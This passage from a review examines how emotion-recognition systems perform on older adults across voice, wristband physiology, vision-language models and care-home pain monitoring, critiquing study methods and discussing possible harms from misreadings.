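The same English-trained program scored 35% on young Italian actors and 32% on older ones. Most of the fall from 62% therefore seems to come from the change of language and recordings, not age. A researcher who compared young English speakers with older Italians could easily have blamed age. Comparing older actors in both languages would have avoided that mistake.

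### Audits by age since 2025

Few researchers have checked speech emotion recognisers for age differences. Fairness studies more often look at gender, as *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) does for models trained on one collection and tested on another. Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few recent tests of age in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* They recruited 12 Danish teenagers and 12 adults aged 55 to 82 (average 67). Each person said "It is time to get ready" in a happy, sad, angry and calm voice, twice in English and twice in Danish. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained on English podcasts rated each recording's valence and arousal, and the researchers measured how far each rating was from a target point for the intended emotion.

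The study found no significant difference between the age groups for any emotion in either language, and concluded that the model is fairly robust to age. That conclusion is too strong, because a comparison with 12 people per group would reliably detect only a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. The model also did poorly for everyone, which left little room for it to do worse on older people. The target points for happiness and anger in the pilot study lay 0.5 from the centre of the scales, so a program that always answered with the centre would miss by 0.5. The model's average misses for those two emotions ranged from 0.44 to 0.59.

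The test's results also reflected both the participants' acting ability and the model's ability to recognize emotion. Several participants found it unnatural to perform an emotion on demand, and one person with acting experience did better than everyone else. Spontaneous speech avoids that problem. Fournier and colleagues' recordings come closest to a fair comparison, because both age groups spoke French and did the same exercises with the same kind of equipment. However, the better results for older adults came from models that combined sound with words and video. For the young adults, sound alone predicted the emotion labels less well than words did, with an average concordance of 0.18 against 0.25.

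Audio language models, general-purpose systems that take in sound and answer in text, have spread quickly, but no published study appears to compare how well they recognize emotion in older and younger voices.

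## What happens when emotion is read from the heart and skin?

Wrinkles in video and hoarseness in audio can mislead emotion software. A wristband that measures sweat and pulse records neither, and it keeps working when the wearer is silent or facing away. These advantages make physiological emotion recognition attractive for elder care. But ageing also changes the heart and skin, and many older people take medicines that change them further.

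### How a wristband estimates arousal

The sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for effort or danger, controls the sweat glands. When someone is startled or stressed, the glands release sweat, and moist skin conducts electricity better. A wristband measures this conductance by passing a tiny current between two electrodes. Liu and Ning (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, put the usual skin conductance level at 2 to 20 microsiemens. Software splits the signal into a slow-moving level, which varies with the surroundings and from person to person, and brief peaks. A peak typically rises within one to three seconds and takes two to ten seconds to fall halfway back. More and higher peaks suggest higher arousal.

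Most wristbands also shine a light into the skin and detect the change in blood volume at each heartbeat. The time between beats gives the heart rate, so an interval of 800 milliseconds means 75 beats a minute. Heart-rate variability is how much these intervals differ. A common measure of it, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between consecutive intervals. For intervals of 800, 840, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the differences are 40, −50 and 40, the squares average 1,900, and RMSSD is about 44 milliseconds. Stress usually raises heart rate and lowers heart-rate variability.

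Developers cut the recording into windows, often 30 or 60 seconds long, compute numbers like these for each window, and train a classifier on them. The labels usually come from the task (mental arithmetic is labeled "stressed", for example) or from the person's own ratings. These signals track arousal much better than valence, because frightened and delighted people may both sweat.

Most of the data come from young people. The participants in DEAP and WESAD averaged about 27 years old, as did the 58 adults in *Beyond the Raw Waveform* (2026), a study of stress. Liu and Ning list the number of participants, device and task for 26 public datasets, but not the participants' ages. They found that 22 studies of stress detection from skin conductance together used only nine of those datasets, most often WESAD.

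### What age and medicines change

Skin conductance usually falls with age because older skin has fewer active sweat glands and each tends to produce less sweat. Heart-rate variability falls too. The heart also responds less to adrenaline, so the same fright tends to raise heart rate less.

*Using apple watch ECG data for heart rate variability monitoring* reports on stress models trained separately for different age bands because heart rate variability changes with age. This did not help much. In the three bands between 18 and 44, the better model's accuracy was 62% to 67%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 62% to 66%.

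Medicines can affect heart rate and sweating more than age itself does. Beta-blockers, commonly used to treat heart disease, slow the heart and limit how fast it can beat, so someone taking one can have a pulse of 75 even when terrified. Some bladder medicines and older antidepressants reduce sweating because they block acetylcholine, the chemical that activates the sweat glands. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that becomes more common with age, also makes the intervals between beats vary for reasons unrelated to emotion.

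The sensors themselves seem to be a smaller problem. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Diverse Populations* (2026) compared wearables with a reference device. Age explained about 4% of the variation in one measure of agreement and had no significant link with the average error. The study covers only heart rate, and dry older skin could make skin conductance harder to record.

### Students and older adults watch the same films

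*Differences between young and older adults in physiological and subjective responses* (Fernández-Aguilar, Latorre and colleagues, 2020) compared 68 Spanish psychology students, aged 19 on average, with 39 people aged 60 to 84. Everyone wore finger sensors while watching film clips chosen to provoke six emotions, and rated their arousal from 1 to 9 after each clip.

The older adults' skin conductance was 6% to 21% lower, depending on the emotion. But it was also about half a standard deviation lower during a neutral clip, and it rose by a similar amount in both groups during the emotional clips. The heart measurements showed a different pattern. The table gives the rise from the neutral clip to each emotional clip as Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations.

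| Emotion | Heart rate, younger | Heart rate, older | Reported arousal, younger | Reported arousal, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.47 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Disgust | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 1.22 |
| Tenderness | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Fear | 0.66 | 0.28 | – | – |
| Amusement | 0.51 | 0.12 | – | – |

For fear and amusement, the rise in reported arousal did not differ significantly between the groups, and the researchers gave no separate figures.

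The older adults reported larger rises in arousal for the other four emotions, but mainly because they started out calmer. During the neutral clip, their reported arousal was 0.69 standard deviations below the students'. After the sad clips, the average ratings were close, at 5.4 for the older adults and 5.0 for the students. A wristband would therefore have recorded a smaller change in heart rate from the older adults, even though they reported about as much arousal as the students.

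The researchers' method of calculating the rise in heart rate may exaggerate the age difference. They compared the average heart rate during the neutral clip with the highest value during the emotional one. The highest value would exceed the average even if the emotional clip had no effect, and by more if the heart rate fluctuates more, as it tends to in young people. On the other hand, none of the participants took medicines that could affect the results, so the difference could be larger among older people in general, many of whom take heart medicines.

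Each clip's intended emotion was also a less accurate label for the older group. It matched the emotion that participants rated highest for 84% to 96% of the students, depending on the emotion, but for only 28% to 67% of the older adults. A dataset like SEED, which takes its labels from the film clips, would therefore mislabel older viewers much more often.

### What a fixed alarm would miss

Smaller responses could cause a device to miss more of older people's emotions. As a simplified example, suppose a wristband sends an alert when someone's heart rate rises by more than 0.5 standard deviations. Suppose also that rises during a fright follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0.66 in younger people and 0.28 in older people, as in the table. The wristband would then detect about 56% of younger people's frights and 41% of older people's.

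A lower cut-off would catch more of the older people's frights but would also cause more false alarms. If heart-rate changes in calm moments average 0 and have the same spread as those during frights, a cut-off of 0.5 produces a false alarm in 31% of calm moments. To catch 56% of the older people's frights, the cut-off would have to fall to 0.12, which would raise false alarms to 45%. Real rates would differ, because the study's effect sizes appear to depend on how much heart rates vary between people, not on how much the rises in heart rate vary.

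Studies also disagree about the size of the age difference. Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues cite a review of 31 laboratory studies in which older people showed the same pattern of bodily response as younger people, only weaker. They also cite Seider and colleagues, who found that older people reacted more strongly than younger ones to sad clips, both in their ratings and in their bodies. *Interoception in Old Age* (Ulus and Aisenberg-Shafran, 2022) lists studies that found weaker, stronger and similar reactions. The material probably explains part of the disagreement, since a film about bereavement may affect an 80-year-old more than a student. If so, a developer who multiplied every older person's signal by a fixed amount would overstate some reactions.

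Ulus and Aisenberg-Shafran also tested how well people notice changes in their own bodies. Eighteen young adults and 20 people aged 73 to 87 looked at emotional pictures, rated the changes they felt, and wore a watch that measured their pulse and blood pressure. The older people's ratings matched the measurements less closely, and blood-pressure medicines explained part of the difference. If an older person's ratings and pulse are only loosely connected, a system trained on self-reports has less to learn from, however many recordings it gets.

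### Systems built on older people's signals

Several groups have built systems using only older people's data. The best-looking result comes from *Emotion Detection in Older Adults Using Physiological Signals from Wearable Sensors* (Onim, Kiselica and Thapliyal, 2025). The researchers recorded 40 healthy people aged 60 to 80 (one recording was corrupted) as they gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of an audience. They trained models on the sensor data to predict how positive, negative and neutral each person's state was, then tested them on people left out of the training. The best model reached an r² of 0.76 to 0.80, where 1 means the predictions match the labels perfectly and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

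Those labels, however, came from iMotions, a commercial program that infers emotions from video of the face. The model therefore learned to predict the program's output, and the r² measures how well it did so. If the program mistook a calm woman's frown lines for negative emotion, as face software often does with older people, a wristband model would score worse for correctly predicting "calm" than for repeating the mistake. The researchers present their system as a way to do without cameras, but all the emotion labels it learned from were based on camera video.

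The face program could also have made the task easier than it looks. When people give a speech, their mouths move, which a face program may score as an expression, and their pulse and wrist movements also change. A model that detected only that someone was speaking might predict the labels quite well. Onim and colleagues also chose their models' settings by their results on the test data, which tends to inflate scores.

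They reasonably wanted to avoid the bias of self-reports, so they used software labels. Labels can also come from measurements of the body. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* describes a 2022 study by Nath and colleagues, who labelled 19 older adults' recordings using cortisol, a stress hormone, in their saliva. Their classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.87. Cortisol doesn't depend on how a face looks, but it indicates only stress and changes too slowly to mark a brief fright.

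In *Arousal Detection in Elderly People from Electrodermal Activity Using Musical Stimuli*, Bartolomé-Tomás, Sánchez-Reolid and colleagues (2020) played eight one-minute pieces to 40 people over 60 from Murcia, Spain. The pieces were all variations on one newly composed melody, in styles from the listeners' youth. Participants wore a wristband and rated their own arousal after each piece. The most accurate type of classifier told high from low arousal correctly 87% of the time for flamenco and 83% for Spanish folk music. For rock and jazz, its accuracy was only 67%, though a different classifier reached 76%. The researchers suggest that flamenco and folk music were more familiar in Murcia and so moved people more.

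The accuracies are probably too high because the researchers divided the recordings at random instead of by person, so the same people could appear in both the training and test data. Liu and Ning cite an emotion dataset on which this overlap raised accuracy by 21.6 percentage points. There were also only 80 recordings per style, so if each counted as one example, the 15% set aside for testing came to about 12 per style.

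Di Campli San Vito, Shakeri and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Real-Time Stress Detection System for Older Adults*, argued that earlier stress detectors had relied mostly on young people's data, and trained theirs on the heart rates of 15 people over 60 during stressful tasks. It had an AUC of 76%, meaning that it would rank a random stressed moment above a random calm one 76% of the time. Few researchers test their system a second time, but they did, in a new experiment with older adults. The AUC fell to 51%, which is about chance, even though the system had been trained on the right age group. The researchers think the AUC fell because the heart-rate data differed significantly between the two experiments. They also found that four heart-rate devices did not give similar enough readings to share one model.

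Nearly all these participants were healthy. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues excluded people with heart disease, and Bartolomé-Tomás and colleagues excluded anyone whose test results suggested depression or poor cognition. *Machine Learning Based Anxiety Detection in Older Adults using Wristband Sensors* (2021) used data from 41 healthy older adults. These studies therefore provide little evidence about people with heart disease, depression or dementia, who are among the most likely to be offered a monitoring device.

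Some evidence about dementia is encouraging. In *Music-induced physiological markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease using machine learning*, people with Alzheimer's disease listened to music labelled with five emotions, and their skin conductance differed significantly between the emotions. That analysis had no healthy comparison group, so it does not show whether their responses were weaker than usual.

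### Has anyone trained on the young and tested on the old?

No published study appears to have trained a model to recognize emotion or stress from young people's bodily signals and then tested it on older people's. Researchers have run that experiment with faces and voices, but they have not measured the effect of missing data from older people on models that use heart and skin signals.

*Behavior and Task Classification Using Wearable Sensor Data* (Gasparini, Grossi and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 students and 20 retired people with an average age of 65 at the University of Tokyo. Participants did mental arithmetic and listened to relaxing sounds such as rain and birdsong, and a separate classifier was trained for each group to tell the two activities apart. Using skin conductance, accuracy was 93% for the students and 92% for the older adults. This is the best evidence that bodily signals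 need not produce a performance gap between age groups, at least when each group has its own model. But the two activities were very different, the retired participants were fairly young for older adults, and the study did not test whether the students' model would have worked on them.

The closest test of transfer between ages concerns physical activity. In *Assessing the Transferability of Physical Activity Type Detection Models*, researchers trained models to recognise activities from movement sensors and tested them on older adults. A model for a knee sensor was 76% accurate when trained on young people and 81% when trained on both young and older people. The 5-point difference is only a rough hint of what might happen with emotion, because movement sensors depend on how people walk, not how they feel, and the combined training set was also larger.

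### Can a personal baseline solve the problem?

A system could adjust for differences between bodies by comparing each person with themselves. Suppose a 25-year-old's skin conductance is 8 microsiemens at rest and 10 under stress, and an 80-year-old's is 2 at rest and 2.5 under stress. A rule that treats anything above 5 as stress would always flag the younger person and never the older one. If the software divides each reading by the person's resting level, both show a 25% rise, and the same rule can work for both.

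Adjusting the features to each person will probably help. *Generalizable Machine Learning for Stress Monitoring from Wearable Devices* (Vos, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that skin conductance is a reliable sign of stress within one person but not always between people. In one study that Liu and Ning review, adjusting the features to each person raised accuracy from 85.3% to 94.7%. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the researchers selected features using the test data. The data also came from WESAD, so the study does not show how much the adjustment would help 80-year-olds.

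Correcting for a baseline removes some age differences better than others. It would remove most of the skin-conductance difference that Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues found, because their older participants started lower but rose about as much as younger ones did. It would not remove the heart-rate difference, because the researchers had already measured each rise from the person's own neutral clip. Correcting that difference would mean scaling each person's signal to their usual range, which requires recordings of them under stress. Scaling also enlarges noise along with the response, so it cannot make a faint response easier to distinguish. It can leave traces of age, too. After Gasparini and colleagues adjusted every signal for the person's own average and spread, a classifier could still tell students from older adults during the arithmetic, with a weighted F1 score of 78%.

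Setting the baseline is also harder for the people who most need monitoring. Someone who has just moved into a care home may be anxious for weeks, and software calibrated during that time would treat anxiety as normal. Another approach is to retrain the model on labelled examples from the user. In a study on WESAD that Liu and Ning cite, 40 windows from each new user raised accuracy by 3.4 points. Someone has to label those windows, and a person with advanced dementia usually cannot.

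Personal models also lose accuracy over time. For *Long-Term Variability in Physiological-Arousal Relationships for Robust Emotion Estimation* (2025), Sakimura, Nagaya and colleagues recorded 24 office workers aged 25 to 64 during two three-month periods. Only six had enough data for personal models. Those models were 77.1% accurate within the first period and 71.6% accurate when applied to the second. Even within the first period they performed weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. The link between heart rate and arousal stayed fairly stable, but the link with the lowest skin-conductance reading changed considerably in some people. Sakimura and colleagues suggest updating such models about every five months. Older people might need updates at less predictable times, because starting a beta-blocker could make a heart-rate baseline wrong within a day.

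## Do general-purpose AI models close the gap?

Most of the systems covered so far learned to recognise emotion from datasets that researchers built for that purpose. A vision-language model (VLM) is a general-purpose model that takes images and text and answers in text, so a developer can show it a photograph and ask how the person seems to feel. No published study appears to have properly tested whether VLMs recognise older people's emotions better than specialised networks do. In tests of a related skill, predicting how older people feel about a picture, VLMs did badly.

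### Why more data might help, and why it might not

VLMs learn from far more pictures than any emotion dataset contains. LAION-5B, for example, is a public collection of billions of captioned web images. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million of its links and found 79,902 usable faces. The sample was about 0.02% of the collection, so the whole would contain roughly 400 million faces. If only one in a hundred belonged to an older person, there would still be 4 million older faces, compared with about 17,000 in AffectNet.

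The age proportions are no better, though. Estimates from two age-estimation programs showed that people aged 20 to 39 were heavily overrepresented. Web data gives VLMs an advantage if a model mainly needs a large number of older faces, but the advantage may be small if older people's share matters more because training favours whatever helps the majority.

Web captions also contain opinions about age. A model that learns from phrases such as "grumpy old man" may link age with anger whatever the face shows. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found weak links between older people and anger or disgust in LAION-5B. But they labeled emotions with Emo-AffectNet, a network that probably learned partly from AffectNet, and networks trained on AffectNet often mistake calm older faces for angry or sad ones. The links could therefore come from the labeling network rather than the images.

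Newer datasets also rely on young annotators. *EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) used image generators to create portraits of people aged 20 to 80, but all 13 of its annotators were between 18 and 44. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled a larger set of 203,201 images, so any mistakes it makes about older faces could pass to models trained on those labels.

### What sentiment software made of the word "old"

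Researchers found age stereotypes in emotion software well before VLMs existed. Sentiment analysis classifies text as positive, neutral or negative, and companies use it to follow opinions about products and politics. In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) took 121 sentences containing "old", "older" or "oldest" from a community of older bloggers. They copied each sentence, changed the age word to "young", "younger" or "youngest", and ran all 242 sentences through 15 popular sentiment tools.

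Tools that look up words in a scored list were 66% more likely to score the "young" sentences as positive rather than neutral. For tools that learned from labelled text, the researchers' statistical model implies almost no difference (1.66 × 0.59 = 0.98). Negative scores did not differ significantly. Individually, only four of the 15 tools significantly favoured "young". Some swapped sentences also make little sense. For example, "Old age is worth waiting for" becomes a remark about young age.

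Díaz and colleagues then looked for subtler associations in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear around it. Subtracting "young" from "stubborn" and adding "old" gave "obstinate", while the reverse gave "courageous". They did this with 500 common adjectives and ten sets of embeddings. Sentences with the resulting "older" adjectives were about 9% less likely to score as positive than sentences with a control word, and those with the "younger" adjectives were about 9% more likely. Embeddings built from Twitter showed the most bias and those built from Wikipedia the least.

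To find the source of the bias, the team trained its own classifier on more than a million tweets, labeled by the emoticons in them. On average, the classifier gave "young" sentences a 59% chance of being positive and "old" sentences 52%. When the team removed the 13,781 tweets that contained either word, the gap shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 0.6. The classifier had plenty of examples about age, but it learned the bias from their labels. The developer of a VLM can hardly remove such examples from billions of web pages, and a model with no examples about age could not learn anything true about it either.

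Díaz and colleagues studied writing about old age rather than writing by older people. Later work has moved closer to the latter by having language models answer as particular kinds of people. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) gave Meta's Llama models personas that varied in age, gender, race, religion and income, and had them predict emotions from a list of 135. Llama was less accurate when simulating underrepresented groups than majority groups. With a physically disabled persona, it labelled 26.5% of emotions "frustration". Stypińska and Franke (2023), in *AI revolution in healthcare and medicine and the (re-)emergence of inequalities*, found that studies of age bias in machine learning were still rare, but those they cite agree that it exists in sentiment analysis, face recognition, emotion recognition and speech recognition.

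### Answering as an older adult

*Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Ridoy, Wasi et al., 2026) compares the feelings that people of different ages reported when viewing pictures with the feelings that VLMs predicted when given a viewer's age. The study did not test how VLMs interpret emotion on faces, so it cannot show whether they misread older people's facial expressions.

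The pictures came from OASIS, a public set of 900 photographs of people, scenes, objects and animals. In an earlier project, 822 people aged 18 to 74 each rated a quarter of them, on a scale from 1 to 7, for either pleasantness (valence) or activation (arousal). Ridoy and colleagues had 17 VLMs from seven developers rate every picture with four different prompts. One prompt mentioned no age, and the others told the model to imagine being 18 to 29, 30 to 59, or 60 or over.

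When given no age, the models predicted people's average pleasantness ratings well, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.92 and a median of 0.89. With the older persona, 16 of the 17 models rated the pictures less pleasant than with the young persona, and the drop was statistically significant for 13. In the OASIS data, older people if anything rated the pictures slightly more pleasant than young people did, which fits the positivity effect.

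| Images | Models: older persona minus young | People: older minus young |
|---|---|---|
| All 900 | −0.10 | +0.11 (could be zero) |
| 113 sensitive and unpleasant | −0.17 | −0.23 |
| 54 sensitive but pleasant | −0.85 | +0.44 |

The sensitive images show nudity, violence or injury. For violence and injury, both the models' ratings and people's ratings were worse for older viewers. For the 54 images that people found pleasant on average, which are mostly nude or erotic, all 17 models gave lower ratings for older viewers, while people's ratings rose with age. The models' lower ratings fit a stereotype of older people as prudish.

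A model can get the average age difference wrong and still identify which pictures older and younger raters judge differently, so Ridoy and colleagues also compared age differences picture by picture. Older raters tended to rate pleasant pictures more positively and unpleasant ones more negatively than younger raters did. A model could therefore appear to reproduce age differences simply by exaggerating how pleasant or unpleasant each picture is. To prevent this, the researchers used a partial correlation, which removes the part of each age difference explained by pleasantness and compares what remains.

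For example, suppose people on average find pictures of a puppy and a beach equally pleasant, and older raters usually score pictures that pleasant 0.2 points higher. If older raters score the puppy 0.4 points higher and the beach no higher, subtracting the usual 0.2 leaves remainders of +0.2 and −0.2. A model gets credit for predicting that the puppy gains more than the beach, but not for predicting that older raters generally score pleasant pictures higher.

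The 17 partial correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.09, where 0 means no relationship. A perfect model would have reached only about 0.6, because the researchers had to estimate people's age differences from a limited number of ratings. The best model reached about 16% of that maximum. The adjustment does not explain the low scores, since the correlations were at most 0.20 without it.

### Signs of a shared stereotype

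The models' written descriptions changed along with their ratings. When the persona was older rather than young, the share of descriptions that mentioned memories rose from 4% to 32%, and the share with words suggesting vulnerability rose from 11% to 21%. The share with words of excitement fell from 16% to 6%. The models were also more likely to choose sadness or fear as the main emotion.

Some of the models' response may have little to do with age itself. Describing a persona as "retired", without giving an age, lowered the models' ratings of much the same pictures and led them to mention memories again. The models' age effects were also far more similar to one another (average correlation 0.43) than to people's, and models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers. The effects therefore most likely come from something all the developers share, such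 as text from the web.

Larger models did not do better. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL series, the smallest model lowered its ratings by 0.02 points for the older persona and the largest by 0.23, but neither matched people's age differences. The older persona also made seven models significantly less accurate at predicting ratings by people aged 60 or over, and made none more accurate. On the 54 sensitive but pleasant pictures, the median error rose from 0.75 points to 1.21.

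Wording may affect the size of the shift. An earlier study, *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), told VLMs a rater's age, gender and country, and sometimes the rater's mood beforehand. Ridoy and colleagues describe the changes as small and inconsistent. In their own study, most alternative wordings gave the same results for pleasantness. An interview-style prompt removed most of the shift but did not improve accuracy.

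### Trying to correct the predictions

Ridoy and colleagues tested six corrections on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, using 300 of the pictures. Two relied on reasoning alone. One told the model not to use age stereotypes, and the other had it criticise its own draft for stereotyping. Neither helped, and together they averaged 42% of pictures with the direction of the age difference right, compared with 51% for the 17 models given the plain prompt. The self-criticism mostly raised all of the older persona's ratings.

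The other four gave the model real age differences in people's ratings of similar pictures. These methods got the direction right for 83% of pictures on average, and one of them, run on the 600 remaining pictures, was right for 85%. However, a simple rule that used only a picture's average pleasantness was right for 94%, with an average error of 0.13 points, compared with 0.21 for the method with human data and 0.51 for the plain prompt. The partial correlation reached only 0.105, so even with human data the model added little beyond what the simple rule already captured.

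### How much can 41 older raters show?

Only 41 of the 822 raters were 60 or over, and 25 of those rated pleasantness. Since each person saw a quarter of the pictures, five to nine of them rated the pleasantness of any one picture. That is too few to average, so the researchers estimated each picture's age difference as a straight-line trend across raters of all ages. The pleasantness raters were 37 on average, so the trend mostly reflects how people in their twenties differ from people in their forties and fifties. If feelings about pictures change mainly after 60, the trend would not show that change.

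The main conclusion held up in several checks. Correlations were similarly low when the 78 raters over 50 were compared with younger raters, and the researchers calculated that their test had a 92% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20. The size of the age difference for the 54 sensitive pictures is less certain. The data are consistent with older people rating them 0.10 to 0.86 points higher, but all 17 models fell below that range. The ratings came from an online US sample with nobody over 74, so they cannot show how well the models predict the feelings of the oldest adults.

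### How well do VLMs read older faces?

Wang compared age groups on FACES, but only with specialised networks. Existing tests of vision-language models mostly compare the models with one another, or compare results across races and genders.

Those tests do not suggest that VLMs are generally ahead. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the best VLMs classified only around 50% of AffectNet pictures correctly, whereas the best specialised networks reach about 68%. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) tested several VLMs on four sets of acted expressions, and a specialised network trained on AffectNet beat them all. The VLMs leaned heavily towards "happy", and their F1 scores for fear and anger were often close to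 zero. Some of the VLMs were small, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial models. One of the four sets, CREMA-D, records its actors' ages, so its results would be easy to split by age.

In the draft manuscript *Do Vision Language Models See Emotions Like Humans?*, Tae, Park and Choi (2026) tested six vision language models (VLMs) on 1,440 computer-generated faces balanced by race and gender, but not by age. Models that answered directly recognised 9% to 27% of sad faces and often mistook sad faces for neutral ones. Two models that reasoned first recognised 55% to 58%. Calling sad faces neutral is the opposite of the mistake that networks trained on AffectNet usually make with older people. If VLMs treat older faces the same way, they would raise fewer false alarms in a care home than those networks but miss more real sadness.

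EmoNet-Face has the widest age range of the VLM tests, with 2,500 AI-generated portraits in its main test set. Four expert annotators rated each portrait for 40 emotions, and VLMs appeared to do little better than guessing. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces much of that failure to the test. One prompt required exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detected three had to add 22 more, which all counted against it. With better measurement, the models agreed with the annotators more closely than the annotators agreed with one another. Both papers' main comparisons pool all ages. Splitting the scores by age would be a useful first check, but a portrait of a sad 80-year-old only shows what an image generator produces for "sad" at that age, which may be a stereotype.

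There is slightly more evidence about CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions from the web. Hosseini and colleagues compared seven models that read facial expressions and found that CLIP and another transformer model had the highest overall bias scores, despite good accuracy. The overall score combines age, gender and race, and the researchers estimated ages with DeepFace, so it is weak evidence about older people.

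*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found that CLIP's associations between faces and character traits change with age, sometimes differently from people's. CLIP linked older men more strongly with warmth, whereas people in an earlier study had rated White men as equally warm at every age. For Black women, the link with competence weakened steeply with age in one set of faces but not in two others. The study covered character rather than emotion, but it shows that CLIP's output can depend on a person's apparent age.

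Suitable recordings for a better test now exist. For *MECO*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) filmed 42 Chinese adults aged 57 to 85 (average age 74) while they watched videos chosen to provoke emotions in older people. Fifteen had mild cognitive impairment. The labels come from the participants' own reports of their feelings. Chen and colleagues tested only a small purpose-built network, but others can use the recordings. MECO has no younger group, so it could not measure an age gap by itself.

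## Where are these systems used on older people, what can go wrong, and what does the law say?

A wrong emotion label does harm only when a person or machine acts on it. A robot that greets a calm woman as though she were sad may puzzle her, but a pain monitor that scores her pain too low may leave her without medicine. The studies described so far measure how often software misreads older people, but none tracked what happened after a wrong reading. Stypińska and Franke wrote in 2023 that there was not yet enough systematic evidence to show how automated decisions in health care affect older adults as a group. Most of the harms below are therefore plausible but undocumented.

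### Companions, watches and care-home cameras

Some social robots have built-in emotion recognition. One seller of Pepper, a humanoid robot, advertises that it recognises emotions on the user's face. Gunes and Churamani report that such features work only partially, and with posed expressions. Older people at home rarely pose their expressions, so such a robot might keep consoling someone who was only listening.

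Wearable devices would tend to make the opposite error. The European Commission gives the example of a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from voice and heart rate and suggests ways to feel better. Older people's heart rates may rise less when they are frightened, so the watch could miss real distress. A relative who relied on it might take the lack of an alert to mean that the wearer was fine.

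Care homes seem to be adopting AI slowly. Jeff Gray, head of the industry group AgeTech Atlanta, told Green (2026), in *What makes AI useful for older adults?*, that American care providers remain wary of letting AI interact directly with the people they look after. Gray described a robot that helps people exercise at home and software that analyses nursing-home records, but neither was presented as reading emotions. Research is further along. Kamiya, Osawa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring emotion recognition in patients with mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's dementia*, filmed 30 patients during group rehabilitation and used facial analysis to study their emotions. Their study does not show that such monitoring is routine.

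A camera in a resident's room could put false entries into a care record. In Wang's test, AffectNet-trained models labelled 62% of older people's neutral photographs sad or angry. At that rate, if the camera took one reading an hour for twelve hours, a resident who was calm all day would have about seven "sad" or "angry" readings by evening, and a doctor who saw them might consider treatment for depression. The error would matter less if staff looked only for changes, because the same facial creases would have produced the same false readings the week before. It would matter most when there was no earlier record to compare, as when someone has just moved in.

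A monitor that misses fear could also do harm. If staff visited less often because they trusted it, a frightened resident could be worse off than with no monitor.

### Pain in people who cannot report it

The strongest case for using these systems on older people is pain assessment. For people with advanced dementia, staff use checklists of facial expressions, sounds and movements. These checklists take time, staff apply them inconsistently, and they cover short periods, although pain often comes and goes. Trained coders can score facial movements precisely, but they can need up to two hours for one minute of video. Software that monitored people continuously could catch episodes that a nurse on a round would miss.

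At least one product, PainChek, is in use. This smartphone app from an Australian company is sold to care homes for residents with dementia. The app uses the phone's camera to check for nine facial movements linked to pain, and a care worker answers questions about the person's voice, movements, behaviour, activity and physical condition. The pain score is the number of items present, out of 42. Among residents with moderate to severe dementia, the developers found that this score agreed closely with the Abbey Pain Scale, a checklist that a carer fills in. That is good evidence for the tool as a whole but a weak test of the camera, which supplies at most nine of the 42 points. The total could still follow the Abbey score even if the camera missed every movement on a stiff face, because a person supplies the other points.

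*Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* tested the facial part alone, using FaceReader. The program found about a third of the movements that human coders had marked. It did better on two important signs of pain, finding 63% of lowered brows and 71% of closed eyes, but found only 36% of tightened eyelids, another common sign. In earlier tests, where mostly young actors posed emotions, it reached about 70%. The paper also cites a study of older people's real pain expressions in which two other programs, OpenFace and Affdex, agreed with human coders about as poorly as FaceReader did here.

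The researchers chose 40 healthy participants from 126 people. They left out 44 whose faces did not respond consistently to pain and 17 whose glasses or hair covered part of the face. Residents with dementia often wear glasses, and some hardly move their faces, so a care home would probably get worse results. Because people's faces barely moved in the videos of harmless warmth, the researchers did not analyse them, and the study has no false-alarm rate for people who feel no pain. They conclude that automatic analysis can at best assist a human observer, who has to check its findings.

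False alarms are a particular worry in old age because permanent creases and folds can look like lowered brows, narrowed eyes and a raised upper lip, which are all signs of pain. Suppose 20 of 100 residents are in pain, and a program flags 14 of them along with 16 of the 80 who are comfortable, so 14 of its 30 alarms are right. If creases doubled the false alarms to 32, only 14 of 46 would be right. Staff might start to ignore the program, or give comfortable people painkillers that can cause drowsiness, constipation and falls.

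Parkinson's disease creates the opposite danger, because a stiff face can hide pain. Asgarian and colleagues found that programs also place landmarks less accurately on the faces of people with dementia. For now, an automatic score is safest as a reason to check on someone, and a low score is a poor reason to withhold treatment.

### Can a face show cognitive decline?

Several groups hope that facial emotion scores could help screen for dementia. In *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment*, Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2022) studied 493 people, 258 from a study of healthy brain ageing and 235 from clinics linked to an Alzheimer's research centre in Atlanta. Participants looked at 20 scenes on a tablet, then saw the same scenes with one object added or removed, while the tablet's camera filmed their faces. Nobody asked them to memorise anything, and the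 pictures were not meant to provoke emotion.

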